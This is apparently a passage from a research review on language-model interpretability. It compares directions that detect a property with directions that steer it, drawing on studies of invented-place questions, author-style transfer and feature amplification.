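Galeone and colleagues found the opposite pattern with questions about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear classifier perfectly separated these from questions about real places. But when the researchers added the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of question, the model refused less often and invented more answers.

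Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the detecting and steering directions doesn't predict whether a direction will steer a model. The angle was about 83 degrees in this case, but so was the angle between two directions that both detected invented places almost perfectly. With thousands of activations, many different directions can carry the same information.

### Authors' styles

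The same problem arises when the aim is to imitate an author. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, steered a small Qwen model to write scientific abstracts in the styles of 203 researchers. In one method, they subtracted the model's activations on its own neutral abstracts from its activations on each researcher's abstracts of the same papers. In another, they trained a network to predict a steering vector from three of the researcher's abstracts.

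The two steering vectors were almost perpendicular, but a separate classifier attributed 34.5% and 35.0% of the resulting abstracts to the right researcher, a difference of one abstract. Since two equally good steering vectors can differ this much, a similar difference between a good detector for an author's style and a good steering vector doesn't by itself show that the model detects and produces the style separately.

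The steering was weak, though. The classifier correctly attributed 53.2% of the real abstracts, and 31.0% of those generated with no information about the researcher, because it could use their subject matter. Popp and colleagues also couldn't rule out that both vectors just made the prose more like human writing in general.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, divided an author's style into aspects such as tone, perspective and figurative language. For each aspect, they had a model rewrite the author's text with the opposite quality, for example by making figurative language literal. They then subtracted the activations on the rewrites from those on text in the author's style.

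The vectors for different aspects had a large part in common, but once Tran and colleagues removed it, 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed in partly opposite directions. Steering with the common part alone scored 0.27 on a measure of similarity to the author's style. Adding the combined remainders raised the score to 0.34, and reversing them lowered it to 0.15. Steering with the remainders alone had a negative effect. Tran and colleagues caution that the common part may come partly from the model that wrote the rewrites.

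Both studies show by intervention that activation vectors can influence an author's style, but neither used its vectors to recognise authors, so they don't show that the same vectors detect it. They also suggest that a single direction is too simple to describe how a model represents an individual writer.

### Why a style may differ from a word

When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature that responded to "primary", the model wrote "school". Amplifying another feature, which responded to "contact", made the model write "lenses". In both cases, the model seems to have continued as if it had just read the word the feature responded to.

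A direction that normally detects a coarse style, such as pirate talk, could also steer the model to write in it. The word after "primary" is seldom "primary", but a passage of pirate talk usually continues as pirate talk, so a direction that signals the style to later layers could make the model write more of it. This would explain why recognition and imitation go together for pirate talk or a cheerful tone, even if they don't rely on identical internal features. Steering this way would work less well for sarcasm, because a sarcastic remark often gets a sincere reply.

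This explanation is inferred from experiments on words, and the evidence that style has separate input and output features is equally indirect. Separate features could explain how a model writes a style it fails to recognise, or recognises an author it can't imitate, but none of these studies traced such a failure to particular features.

A more direct test would be to remove a model's pirate direction, then check whether the model can still write pirate talk on request and distinguish other people's pirate talk from a history of piracy. If both abilities declined while unrelated ones survived, the model would be using that direction for both. Ackerman and Panickssery came closest when they removed the authorship vector, but they tested only the model's judgements, not its writing.
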